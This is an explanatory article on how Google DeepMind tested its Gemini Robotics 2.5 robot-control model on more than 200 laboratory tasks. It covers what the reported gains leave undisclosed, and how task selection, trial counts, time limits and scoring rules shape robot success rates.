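# How Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 laboratory tasks

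## What Gemini Robotics 2.5 is and what DeepMind reported

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is an artificial intelligence model that controls robots. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 10 November 2026, for now only to its robotics partners. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produces the movements of a robot's arms and hands and, on a humanoid, the rest of the body. Parada (2026) announced the model on DeepMind's blog in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. DeepMind had tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks and reported that it succeeded more often and worked faster than its predecessors.

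Most robots have no such model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes them as following a fixed program, or a human operator's remote control, through a narrow and repetitive sequence. A welding arm that follows a fixed program returns to the same point every time, so it misses a part that lies ten centimetres to the left. A VLA computes each movement from what the cameras show at the time.

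### From an instruction to a movement

In a demonstration of the preceding version, Gemini Robotics 2, DeepMind's team told a humanoid robot to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and placed the can in the bin.

The instruction contains no coordinates, so the model has to find everything in the images. A VLA does this in a loop. The robot's cameras take a picture, and the model receives it together with the instruction. The model has to work out which part of the image is the watering can, how the hand should approach it and what the legs should do meanwhile. It outputs a short series of numbers, which are in effect target positions for the joints over the next moment. The motors move the joints toward those positions, the cameras take another picture, and the process repeats.

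The robot takes new images at the start of every round, so it can adjust if the can slips or someone nudges the table. Small errors can also grow from one round to the next. A hand that closes a centimetre too early may tip the can into a position that appeared in none of the training examples, making the next command less reliable.

The skill comes from those examples. Developers take a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and images and train it further on recordings of robots at work, instead of writing rules for specific objects such as watering cans.

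For a longer job, the system must also keep track of which steps remain and whether the last one worked. DeepMind gives this task to a second model, the embodied reasoning model (ER). According to Parada, the ER takes the user's request, plans the steps, calls the VLA to carry them out and tracks progress until the job is done. The two models communicate in ordinary language. In version 1.5, released in September 2025, the ER sends the VLA a plain-language instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025).

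For the watering can, the ER might send "walk to the table", then "pick up the watering can", then "carry it to the shelves", then "put it in the green bin". (Parada's post gives only the overall instruction, so this split is an illustration.) After each step, the ER has to judge whether the robot has finished. This can be hard because a light bulb in its socket, for example, looks much the same whether or not it is tight. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a test of this ability in which the model sorted each frame of a video into one of five bands, from 0–20% complete up to 80–100%. If the robot drops the can halfway, the ER can have the VLA try the step again. The ER can also stop the robot when a person comes too close.

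So a robot that runs on both models can fail because the ER plans a wrong step or ends one too early, or because the VLA fumbles a correctly planned step. A single success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot met the task's goal, does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

### The robots and their hands

Roboticists call a robot's body its embodiment and the part that touches objects its end effector. Both matter for test results, because skills learned on one body transfer badly to another. DeepMind has worked extensively on this problem, and Parada reports that the small version of Gemini Robotics 2, which runs on the robot's own computer, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

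The robot with the watering can was Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. Gemini Robotics 2 was the first of DeepMind's models to control a humanoid's whole body. The earlier ones moved only the upper body, for work at a table.

Apollo 2 can use the SharpaWave, a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, meaning it can move in 22 independent ways. A two-fingered parallel gripper has only one degree of freedom, opening and closing. The model therefore has to control far more movements at once when it drives the hand, but the hand can attempt tasks that most grippers can't do. Parada gives tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag as examples. DeepMind also uses the Franka Duo, a two-armed robot with parallel grippers, for tasks such as packing objects tightly together.

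"Can" covers a wide range of reliability here. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the figures from DeepMind's own charts for version 2. The site calls the measure accuracy, which seems to mean the share of attempts that succeeded. With SharpaWave hands, Apollo reached 40% on the ziplock task, 44% on tying a trash bag and 32% on a task with a dustpan. It unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time and screwed one in 36% of the time. That is the same robot with the same hands, and only the direction of the job has changed. (Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread first, which is probably where most attempts went wrong.)

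With a different hand, the Inspire, Apollo picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. The Franka Duo scored 74.2% on general picking and placing. A success rate for Gemini Robotics 2 or 2.5 means little unless the robot, hand and task are also specified.

### Four releases in twenty months

The line began on 12 March 2025 with the first Gemini Robotics model and the first ER model. In an example from Google DeepMind (2025), the ER model could use an image of a coffee mug to propose a two-fingered grasp on the handle and a safe path for the arm. Version 1.5 followed on 25 September 2025, with a VLA that could explain its reasoning about a movement in words. Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, added whole-body control, the SharpaWave hand and robots that work in teams.

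Version 2.5 came a little over three months later. DeepMind presents it as better with everyday tools and with delicate or flexible objects, according to *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids* (Daws, 2026). The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, goes further and advertises "human-level dexterity" with 22-degree-of-freedom hands. In July Parada had described that level as something DeepMind was still working towards, and DeepMind's robotics director, Kanishka Rao, has said robots remain far from human precision. The product page's claim is best read as advertising until someone publishes a comparison with people.

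### The headline figures

The fullest account of the results is 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report that the Chinese news site ifeng published the morning after the release. Citing DeepMind's blog, it gives these figures:

- DeepMind's team evaluated the model on more than 200 real tasks.
- The success rate was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task.
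- The robots completed tasks 20% to 30% faster.

All of these are laboratory results. *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026) repeats the 30% to 100% range for Argentine readers.

A baseline is the older model that developers compare the new one with. The percentages for success make most sense as gains relative to the old success rate. A relative gain of 30% raises a success rate of 40% to 52%, and a gain of 100% raises it to 80%. If the figures were percentage points, a gain of 100 would mean that the old model always failed at some type of task and the new one always succeeds, which is hard to believe of a whole category of physical work.

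Some reports gave only the upper end of each range. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, wrote that success rates rose by up to 100% on some tasks and speed by up to 30%. This is accurate, but the lower end is more informative. "Up to 100%" would still be true if the success rate had doubled on one type of task and not changed on any other. The full range shows that even the type that improved least had a success rate 30% above the baseline.

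The full version also has a limit, because the range applies to types of task. Within a type that gained 30% overall, performance on individual tasks may have stayed the same or declined. Readers also can't work out the average gain from the two ends of the range, because it depends on how many of the 200 tasks fell into each type.

Two other percentages from the same day are easy to confuse with these. The 96% success rate in many headlines comes from a separate trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The 99.5% is the rate at which another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted jailbreaks (instructions worded to get around a safety rule) in a different test called ASIMOV-Jailbreak. Both 凤凰网 and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) report this result.

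### What DeepMind disclosed with them

Checking a claim like "30% to 100% higher" requires knowing what tasks the robots did, how many times they tried each one, what counted as success and which model was used for comparison. The table shows how much of this information the two Chinese reports relay from DeepMind's announcement.

| Detail of the 200-task evaluation | What 凤凰网 and 宋 report |
| --- | --- |
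| Number of tasks | More than 200 |
| List of tasks | Three examples: portioning food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box, pipetting liquid |
| Types of task | No list; 宋 names skills that the tasks combine, such as using advanced tools and handling deformable or fragile objects |
| Robots and end effectors | Not given |
| Trials per task | Not given |
| Rules for scoring a trial | Not given |
| Baseline | An earlier model, without its name or version |
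| Success rates | The range of gains only, with no rate for either model |
| Speed | The range of gains only, with no times |
| Raw results | None |

Both reports also state that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the length of the task in the Mercedes-Benz trial. Neither report says this about the laboratory tests.

The most serious gap is the lack of any actual success rate. The headline range is consistent with a type of task going from 20% to 40% or from 48% to 96%, since both are improvements of 100%. In the first case the robot still fails more often than it succeeds, while in the second it might be ready for supervised work.

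The number of trials also matters. Suppose a robot attempts a task ten times with each model, and succeeds four times with the old one and six times with the new. That is a relative gain of 50%, well inside DeepMind's range, but two lucky attempts could explain it. If the results were pooled over dozens of tasks, luck would be hard to credit for a gain of that size. DeepMind may well have pooled its results this way, since it reports gains by type of task, but without the counts, readers can't judge how reliable each figure is.

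The baseline is also unnamed. Gemini Robotics 2, which 2.5 replaced, is the obvious candidate, but Abel refers to earlier versions in the plural. The same percentages would be much less impressive if the comparison were with the 2025 models.

DeepMind published more detailed results for earlier versions. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 1.5* has a chart of progress scores, which give a robot partial credit for the steps it completes in an unfinished task. Version 1.5 scored 0.83 on tasks like those in its training and 0.54 on tests that called for unfamiliar movements. The version 2 charts, available in July, gave a figure for each named task and showed that the model had trouble screwing in a light bulb. The ranges reported for 2.5 do not show whether the newer model still has trouble with that task.

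Developers often publish such details in a technical report or a model card, a short document on how they tested a model and what its limits are. Version 2 came with a technical report on safety. Neither Chinese report mentions either kind of document for 2.5, nor does the text of the product page, but DeepMind may have published one elsewhere.

Outsiders have little chance of filling the gaps by running the tests themselves. The model is open only to Google's robotics partners, and 凤凰网 adds that DeepMind has not said whether or when the public will get it. A second DeepMind page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5* but covering the whole family of models, offers a waitlist for people who want to test them. At the July release, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* put the number of testers at more than 100, but they work with the model on DeepMind's terms.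 Of the two models that divide the work, DeepMind opened only the planner, ER 2, to developers in July and kept the VLA for early-access partners.

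## Choosing the tasks

A laboratory's success rate is an average over the tasks its engineers chose. Gemini Robotics 2 would have scored well on a set full of tasks like unscrewing a light bulb and poorly on one full of tasks like screwing it in. The choice of tasks also limits what the evaluator can claim. If every task takes place at a table, the results don't show how well a humanoid can squat and reach under a shelf.

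Three tasks from the 2.5 evaluation are known: serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid. They show why advanced tools and deformable or delicate objects are hard for a robot.

### Tongs, ribbon and pipette

Tongs move the point of contact away from the hand. If the tips are 20 centimetres beyond the fingers, a three-degree tilt of the wrist shifts them by about a centimetre, which is enough to miss a cherry tomato. The tongs can also twist in the robot's grip when they bump the bowl, so the same wrist position then puts the tips in a different place. The model has to detect the change from the camera images, often while the hand blocks part of the view.

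A ribbon is hard for a robot to handle because it has no fixed shape. Six numbers are enough to describe a gift box's position and orientation (three for each), but a ribbon takes many more because it can bend at every point along its length. Pulling one end moves the rest in ways that depend on friction and on how the ribbon was lying. Even folding a single towel is among the trickiest tasks for robots, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *Robots are finally folding towels*. To tie a bow, the robot has to keep the ribbon taut with one hand while the other makes a loop. A mistake in the first crossing may not show until the robot pulls the bow tight and it falls apart.

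Delicate objects are difficult because a robot can easily apply too much force, and a camera shows a crushed strawberry only after the damage. Gemini Robotics 1.5 took only text and images as input, according to Google DeepMind's product page, so it apparently had no touch signal to warn it earlier. It could still handle soft food at least some of the time. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) illustrated that release with a picture of a claw placing red grapes in a container.

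Pipetting with the hand-held pipettes common in laboratories requires precise tool use. A person presses the plunger to a first stop, dips the tip into the liquid, lets the plunger rise slowly, moves to the next vessel and presses past the first stop to empty the tip. If the plunger rises too fast, air gets in and the volume is wrong. A five-fingered hand can hold the pipette and work the plunger with its thumb, while a two-fingered gripper can hardly do both. 凤凰网 does not mention what kind of pipette DeepMind used or whether the robot had to deliver an exact volume. Measuring out 50 microlitres would be far harder than squirting some liquid into a beaker.

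Each task mixes several skills, so evaluators can't tell from a failure alone which one was missing. To find out, they can build pairs of tasks that differ in one respect. For example, if a robot can tie a ribbon round a wooden block but not round a thin cardboard box, it can evidently handle the ribbon and is probably pressing too hard.

The three examples are also a poor guide to the rest of the set, because companies tend to pick striking tasks for an announcement. All three are tasks done with the hands. DeepMind advertises on its product page a model that can step, squat and bend, but it is unknown whether any of the more than 200 tasks required these movements.

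### The design of the 1.5 evaluation

Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini Robotics 1.5 describes an earlier set of similar size, with 230 tasks on three robots: the two-armed tabletop ALOHA, a two-armed Franka, and Apptronik's humanoid Apollo. DeepMind built that set by extending the one for the first Gemini Robotics model. It may have extended the set again for 2.5, but none of the accounts of 2.5 confirm this.

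One group of tasks tests generalization, the ability to cope with things that differ from the training examples. These are short tasks, and DeepMind varies them along four axes. The table applies the axes to the ribbon task. (The ribbon examples are illustrations and do not come from DeepMind.)

| Axis | What the evaluator changes | The ribbon task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual | Background, lighting, textures or distracting objects | The same box and ribbon on a patterned tablecloth, with scissors and tape lying nearby |
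| Instruction | Wording, spelling, language or level of detail | "Make this look like a present", "tie a ribon on the box", or the request in Spanish |
| Action | The starting arrangement or the particular object, so that the robot has to move differently | The box turned by 45 degrees, or a wider and stiffer ribbon |
| Task | The whole task and its surroundings | Tying a ribbon round a bunch of flowers in a kitchen, for a robot that has never practised with flowers |

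A robot that passes the visual test can probably move to another room without more training. If it passes the instruction test, its users don't have to learn a fixed set of commands. In both cases, though, the robot can succeed by repeating movements it already knows. The action test is the one that requires different movements, and it was where Gemini Robotics 1.5 got its 0.54. On Google DeepMind's chart, the other changes cost the model far less: from 0.83 on familiar tasks, its progress score fell to 0.81 with visual changes and 0.76 with changed instructions. (These scores probably describe ALOHA alone, since the chart includes the first Gemini Robotics model and DeepMind made that comparison on no other robot.)

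The score for entirely new tasks was 0.70. This wasn't the lowest score, even though DeepMind calls task generalization the most comprehensive kind because the robot has to cope with a new scene, a new instruction and new movements all at once. This is probably because each axis of generalization had its own tasks. A new task such as putting an unfamiliar toy in an unfamiliar box may need only simple movements, while engineers probably picked the action tasks because they required difficult ones. The scores therefore depend partly on which tasks the engineers put in each group, and can't be used to rank the kinds of generalization by difficulty.

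The average score also depends on how many tasks of each kind are included. If Gemini Robotics 1.5's scores held across a set of 200 tasks, 180 familiar tasks and 20 action tasks would give an average of about 0.80. With 100 of each, the same robot would average below 0.69.

DeepMind built two other groups of tasks to answer narrower questions. The first covers transfer between robots. DeepMind tested several versions of the model on each robot, using tasks for which it had recorded training examples only on a different robot. Versions trained on a single robot's recordings did poorly. Another version was trained on recordings from all three robots but without Motion Transfer, a training method meant to align what the model learns from different bodies. This let DeepMind separate the effect of the extra recordings from that of Motion Transfer. On ALOHA, which already had plenty of recordings,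 adding those of other robots made little difference unless DeepMind also used Motion Transfer. On Apollo, which had few, the extra recordings helped more than Motion Transfer did.

The second group consists of longer tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour. DeepMind ran them with and without the model's written reasoning, and progress scores were considerably higher with it.

For 2.5, DeepMind reported gains "depending on the type of task". Those types could be many things, such as the four axes, skills like tool use, or the categories in the July charts for version 2. *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post about those charts by the software vendor eesel AI, includes a caption in which DeepMind separates whole-body tasks, dexterous tasks with grippers and dexterous tasks with multi-fingered hands, and concedes that multi-fingered work "remains challenging". The types matter because a doubled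 success rate for multi-fingered hands would mean progress on a known weakness, while a doubled rate on new instructions would mean that the model had become better at understanding people, but not necessarily more dexterous.

### Trained skills, unfamiliar tasks and specialists

A good score on familiar tasks means that the model has learned what its developers showed it. This may be what a factory wants if it plans to record its own examples. But the score is weak evidence that a robot can do a job nobody has shown it, and testing that requires unfamiliar tasks.

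Deciding which tasks count as unfamiliar is hard. The robot recordings for Gemini Robotics 1.5 covered thousands of tasks. If one showed a robot tying shoelaces, tying a bow on a gift box would be only partly new, because the crossing and the loops are much the same. Outsiders would need to compare the list of training tasks with the list of test tasks, and they don't have either list for 2.5.

An evaluator can also test one general model on everything or post-train a separate specialist for each task, and this choice can greatly affect the results. In the model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, the small version of the July model, Google DeepMind (2026) plots success rates against the average hours of data per task. On the SO101 robot, the rate rises from 6.7% with the least data to 53.3% with the most. On the Dexmate, it rises from 24.4% to 75.6%. Someone who saw only the results with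 the most data would therefore think the model three to eight times as good as someone who saw only those with the least.

The amount of training data also affects comparisons between models, so two engineers could report quite different improvements from the same pair of models by choosing different amounts. On the Dexmate, the older On-Device model scored 13.3% with the least data and 33.3% with the most, and the new model's relative gain over it rose from 83% to 127%. On the SO101, the older model scored zero with the least data, so the relative gain can't be calculated there.

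DeepMind's 2025 technical report leaves the first Gemini Robotics model out of the generalization charts for the Franka and Apollo because it had existed only as post-trained specialists on those robots. According to a footnote, these specialists could handle little beyond variations of their trained tasks. Gemini Robotics 1.5 ran on all three robots as a single model without post-training, and the July figures for version 2 also came from one model.

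Given that history, DeepMind probably tested 2.5 as a general model too. The product page describes a single model for robots of any size, but that doesn't establish how DeepMind tested it. None of the accounts of the 200 tasks specify how many were familiar, how many were new or whether DeepMind post-trained the model for any of them, so the headline gains could reflect any combination of these.

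Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed no card for Gemini Robotics 2 or 2.5 in late November, so readers could not look there for how the tasks were chosen. The page did list five other robotics cards, including those for 1.5, On-Device 2 and ER 2.

### Practising with Argon

DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose Google model from October 2026, to help train Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon built simulated practice spaces from a single camera view, examined recordings of failures, and proposed fixes.

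Rao (2026) described methods of this kind in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, four weeks before the release of Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon uses images from a robot's camera to build a "simulation twin", a virtual copy of the scene whose objects are meant to behave physically like the real ones. The robot can then practise in the copy, where it can drop a virtual gift box a thousand times without anyone having to pick it up.

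In one of Rao's examples, Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and had to throw drink cans into a pedal bin. Spot had to stand on three legs to press the pedal. Argon made a jointed copy of the bin in MuJoCo, an open-source physics simulator, and practised balancing there. Spot then pressed the real pedal and dropped the can in.

A single camera view does not show the back of the box, the weight of its contents or the stiffness of the ribbon, so the simulated copy depends on guesses about them. If a guess is wrong, the robot may learn a movement that works only in simulation. A ribbon is probably among the hardest objects to copy, for the same reasons it is hard to tie.

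For recordings, Rao describes hindsight labelling, in which Argon reviews a finished attempt and estimates how far the robot had got at each moment. In a failed attempt to tie a bow, the estimate might rise steadily until the second loop and then drop sharply. Developers could then record more examples of that loop or have the robot practise in simulation from just before it. Rao's post is about Argon, not the new model, so it is unknown how much these methods contributed to 2.5.

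This kind of practice affects what the evaluation measures if the virtual copy shows the test bench itself, with the same table, box and ribbon. The success rate would still be accurate for that ribbon after practice, but it would no longer be good evidence of how well the robot ties other ribbons.

Recordings of failures can have the same effect, though less obviously. If developers watch the robot fail a test task, fix that weakness and run the test again, the task has become part of the training, even if no recording of it enters the training data. After several rounds, the score may rise much faster on the test tasks than on anything else. There is no sign that DeepMind trained 2.5 on its test tasks in either way, but the published accounts don't cover the question.

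A common safeguard is for the evaluator to hold back some tasks until the model is final and let the developers practise on the rest. If the model scores similarly on both sets, practice has probably not distorted the result.

Rehearsal is sensible in other settings. A car manufacturer wants a robot that has practised on a copy of its production line, and has no reason to care how the robot would do in a kitchen. But it would be a mistake to present a rehearsed score as a measure of general ability, or to compare a new model that has rehearsed with an old one that has not. When Google DeepMind compared Gemini Robotics 1.5 with its older On-Device models in 2025, it similarly warned that this was "not an apples-to-apples comparison", partly because the older models had trained on less data.

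### Two hundred tasks or twenty

Robot time is scarce. Someone has to reset the scene after every trial, for example by putting a ribbon back, and testing two models takes twice as many trials as testing one. Suppose a laboratory has 500 robot hours and each trial takes five minutes, including the reset. That allows 6,000 trials, or 3,000 for each model, which works out to 15 trials per task with 200 tasks or 150 with 20 tasks.

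Fifteen trials give only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate on one task. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points by chance alone. With 150 trials, the typical error is about four points. DeepMind seems to have used few trials at times. The SO101 rates of 6.7% and 53.3% match one and eight successes in 15 attempts, though a larger number of trials could give the same percentages.

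For a claim about robot work in general, however, the wide set is better. The average then has two sources of error, the luck of individual trials and the luck of which tasks ended up in the set. The typical error is roughly

√(*s*² / *T* + *v* / (*T* × *n*))

where *T* is the number of tasks, *n* the number of trials per task, *s* how much success rates vary from task to task (their standard deviation) and *v* the variance of a single trial. The product *T* × *n* is 3,000 however the laboratory divides its time, so the second term stays the same. The first term shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the average success rate is 50% and *s* is 25 percentage points, the typical error is about 5.6 points with 20 tasks and 1.9 points with 200.

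The formula assumes that the engineers drew their tasks at random from the jobs they want to make claims about. Nobody does quite this, because engineers choose tasks that fit on the bench, that they can reset quickly and that their robots have some chance of completing. Adding more tasks like these makes the average more precise, but it still describes only tasks that are convenient to test.

Simulation can replace some real trials and uses no robot time. During the development of Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind did over 90% of its test runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and found that models ranked in much the same order there as on real robots. Simulation is therefore useful for choosing between versions of a model, but DeepMind still considered real trials necessary to determine how good a model is.

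DeepMind chose a broad set of more than 200 tasks, which suits a claim about a general model. A laboratory manager who wants to buy a pipetting robot needs many trials of that one task. Even if the robot succeeded in all 15 of its pipetting trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Showing that it fails less than once in a hundred attempts would take about 300 pipetting trials without a failure.

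## Running and scoring a robot trial

A trial is one attempt at one task from a set starting arrangement. Gemini Robotics 2, using SharpaWave hands, sealed a ziplock bag in 40% of its attempts. That rate depends on the model, how the bag lay on the table, how long the robot had, and whether a zip with a small gap at one end counted as sealed. An evaluator should decide these points in writing before the first trial, because deciding them afterwards makes it tempting to favour the robot. The ziplock procedure below is an illustration, not DeepMind's own.

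### Setting up the attempt

Suppose the evaluator starts with a one-litre press-seal bag that contains 200 grams of dry rice and lies flat with its open end facing the robot. If every trial starts this way, the success rate applies only to that position. The evaluator therefore writes down perhaps ten arrangements, including some with the bag turned or the two sides of the opening stuck together, and photographs each one. Before a trial, an operator lays the photograph over the live camera picture and moves the bag until the two match closely. The match is never perfect because thin plastic creases differently every time.

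The evaluator then gives the robot the instruction "seal the bag" once, using the same words in every trial. A longer instruction such as "pinch the zip at the left end and slide your fingers to the right" would do part of the planning for the robot. If an ER model plans the steps, the evaluator should also save the instructions that the model sends to the VLA, so that a bad plan can later be told from a clumsy movement. When Google tested ER 2, it also separated the two by running the planner with a real VLA, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person controlling the robot remotely. If the person is competent, most of the remaining failures should come from the planner.

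The clock starts when the robot receives the instruction. The time limit can change the score a great deal, even when it seems reasonable, as two minutes does for a ziplock bag. *CaPtain* (Fan, He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that writes robot-control programs. On two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and stacking cubes, the model succeeded in 75.0% of trials under the benchmark's standard limit. With the full length of an episode available, it managed 20 of 20 lifts and 19 of 20 stacks, or 97.5%, so most of its failures under the standard limit happened because it was too slow.

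The same effect could have influenced the 2.5 results, because DeepMind reported that the robots had become 20% to 30% faster as well as more successful. If the time limit was tight, a slower model would fail some attempts that it could have finished a few seconds later, while a faster model would finish them in time. Part of the reported gain in success would then come from the gain in speed, which would be counted twice. If the limit was generous, the effect would be small.

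During the attempt, a person stands by with an emergency stop. Under the simplest rule, the trial counts as a failure if anyone presses the stop or touches the robot, the bag or the table, because even nudging the bag a centimetre closer can turn a failure into a success. The evaluator lists any exceptions in advance, such as a power cut.

Trials in which the robot asks for help need their own scoring rule. In July Parada introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a safety benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the ER model can predict that a task is impossible and ask for human help when it is uncertain. A robot that asks for help with a torn bag has behaved sensibly but hasn't sealed the bag. The evaluator can record such trials as a separate outcome, so that the results show the robot's caution without counting it as success.

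### Deciding whether the bag is sealed

A full success rule for this task could read as follows:

> To succeed, the robot must close the zip along its whole length, let go of the bag and move both hands clear of it within two minutes of receiving the instruction. The bag must have no tears, and all the rice must be inside. Nobody may touch the robot, the bag or the table during the trial. To check the zip, the judge holds the bag upside down over a tray for five seconds. If any rice falls out, the trial fails.

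The robot has to let go of the bag because its hand could be holding an unsealed zip closed. The judge turns the bag over because rice will fall through a gap of a few millimetres that is nearly invisible from above.

Suppose that in 50 attempts the robot seals 20 bags properly and leaves another 10 that look sealed but leak. Its success rate is 40% under the rice test and 60% if a judge only looks at the bags. The second rate is 50% higher for the same robot, a difference as large as some of the improvements DeepMind reported for 2.5. A comparison between two models is therefore fair only if both are scored by the same rule, and an older model's published rate can be used only if its rule is known to match.

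A success rate treats a robot that never found the bag the same as one that left a tiny gap. A progress score separates them:

| Score | Furthest point the robot reached |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | It never held both sides of the opening |
| 0.2 | It held both sides of the opening |
| 0.4 | It pressed the zip together at one end |
| 0.6 | It closed at least half of the zip |
| 0.8 | It closed the whole zip as far as the judge could see, but the trial failed the success rule |
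| 1 | The trial met the success rule |

In this version, the robot keeps its points even if it later reopens the zip. An evaluator could instead score only the final state, which would give lower scores.

Google DeepMind used progress scores as the main measure for Gemini Robotics 1.5 because it considered them finer-grained and especially useful for long tasks. This kind of scoring is common. For example, *Inspect Robots* (2026) presents a toolkit of the same name for testing AI models on robots, and demonstrates it by scoring completion from 0% to 100% on tasks such as capping a pen and stacking bowls.

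The drawback of partial credit is that a robot can average a high score without ever finishing a task. A model that leaves a small gap in every bag, scoring 0.8 each time, would average 0.8 without sealing any. A model that seals 70% of the bags and gets no further than holding the opening in the rest would average 0.76 and rank lower. For the same reason, the 0.83 that Gemini Robotics 1.5 scored on familiar tasks is not an 83% success rate. DeepMind put the corresponding success rates in an appendix. For its tests of transfer between robots, it showed both measures side by side to make clear that the robots had completed tasks and not just started them.

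After the judge records the result, someone resets the scene by opening the zip, smoothing the plastic and placing the bag in the next arrangement on the list. Zips loosen with use, so the evaluator should replace the bag after a fixed number of trials, and do so equally often for each model.

### How DeepMind compared models in 2025

For every comparison in its Gemini Robotics 1.5 report, Google DeepMind used what it called A/B/n testing on real robots. An A/B test compares two versions, and the "n" stands for any further versions. The team alternated between all the models in a comparison on the same robot work cell, instead of finishing one model before starting the next, so a change in the light or a loosened joint during the day would affect all the models.

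This is a good design, and DeepMind describes it better than any other part of its procedure. In the report's account of the method, the team doesn't give the number of trials per task or say whether the people running the robots knew which model was in control. The team published averages with standard errors, which indicate how far chance could have moved each average.

The team matched the look and physical behaviour of the virtual scenes to the real ones for the simulated tests it ran during development. The ranking of the models in simulation then largely held on real robots, though a model that succeeds in 70% of simulated trials may have a different success rate on a real robot.

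Outsiders don't know whether DeepMind alternated the models on the same robots when it tested Gemini Robotics 2.5. DeepMind's product page also omits the trial counts, scoring rules, time limit, rule for interventions, number of discarded trials and who judged them. DeepMind may well have kept its 2025 procedure, since it already had a work cell and a benchmark set up for it. If so, the hardware probably didn't make the comparison unfair, but the other details could still change the figures.

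### Where errors get in

An operator who wants the new model to do well can help it without meaning to. Laying the bag with the two halves of the zip almost touching makes the task easier, and after a few hours the operator may know which positions each model handles best. Alternating the models doesn't prevent this. The list of arrangements should be fixed in advance, and every model should be run from each one. A computer should also randomize the order of the models so that the operator doesn't know which is next.

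Test conditions change even when everyone is careful. Rubber fingertips wear smooth, cameras get knocked, and afternoon sun puts a glare on the plastic. If a laboratory tests the old model on Monday, replaces the fingertips, and tests the new model on Tuesday, it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fingertips. Alternating between the two models mostly solves this problem. The order within each pair of trials should still vary, because a zip loosens with use, which makes the task easier for a model that always goes second.

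Judges can score the same trial differently, especially when it is a near miss. It helps to have a written scoring rule and a second judge who scores the videos independently. If the two judges disagree on 8 of 100 trials, readers know roughly how much of the result depends on opinion.

Readers are least likely to notice errors caused by discarding trials. Suppose two models each succeed in 15 of 30 trials, and the operator then drops five of the new model's failures because "the arm was acting up". The new model now has 15 successes in 25 trials, or 60%, which is a relative gain of 20% over the other model even though both performed equally. Some trials must be discarded, for example when a cable comes loose. The evaluator should list acceptable reasons beforehand and publish the number of discarded trials. Ideally, the evaluator would also decide whether to discard a trial without knowing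 its outcome, and rerun the matching trial for the other model.

RoboArena (2025), an evaluation project run across several universities, uses blind comparison, which deals with several of these problems. An evaluator chooses a task and a scene, then runs two models one after the other from the same starting conditions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator scores both attempts and records which was better. The organisers combine the preferences from all the sites into one ranking.

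A common way to build such a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each robot model a strength and assumes that

*P*(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two strengths. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, its strength is about 1.5 times B's. If B is twice as strong as C, then A should beat C about 75% of the time, even if nobody has run that pair. This makes it possible to combine results from laboratories that tested different pairs on different tasks.

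However, the ranking only shows how the models compare with each other. A model can win most of its comparisons by leaving slightly smaller gaps in bags that all leak, so a buyer would still need a success rate. Blinding can also fail, because an evaluator who has watched both models for an hour may recognise the faster one. This is a real possibility with 2.5 if the speed gains are visible. The ziplock task can easily avoid this problem if someone carries the bag after each trial to a judge in another room, who hasn't seen the robot and turns the bag upside down to check for leaks.

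### An evaluation with full counts

*ACE-CaP-0* (ACE-CaP Team, 2026) reports the kind of results that are missing for 2.5. The team had a coding agent (Claude Opus 5.5) write a separate program for each task, whereas DeepMind trained a VLA. The agent tested and revised each program on a robot with two arms and three cameras, and could ask a person to demonstrate by guiding the arms by hand. The team then froze each program and ran it 30 times, with no person or coding agent controlling the robot.

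| Task | Successes in 30 trials | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a charger into a socket | 30 | 100.0% |
| Put scattered chicken pieces on a plate | 29 | 96.7% |
| Nest several cups | 28 | 93.3% |
| Turn a parcel to a target orientation | 28 | 93.3% |
| Remove a bottle cap | 27 | 90.0% |
| Put flower stems in a vase | 27 | 90.0% |
| Put a pair of shoes in a box | 27 | 90.0% |
| Pack bread bags in a box | 25 | 83.3% |
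| All tasks | 221 of 240 | 92.1% |

The team developed its method on the charger task, trying six set-ups, and the perfect score seems to come from the one that worked best. Without that task, the total is 191 of 210, or 91.0%, so the task has little effect on the overall result.

The team gives each task's objective in a single line, and for the chicken task it's unclear whether leaving a piece on the table counts as a failure. The 92.1% also can't be compared directly with DeepMind's 40% on the ziplock bag. The two figures measure different abilities, because each of the eight programs does one job that the agent has practised, on one robot.

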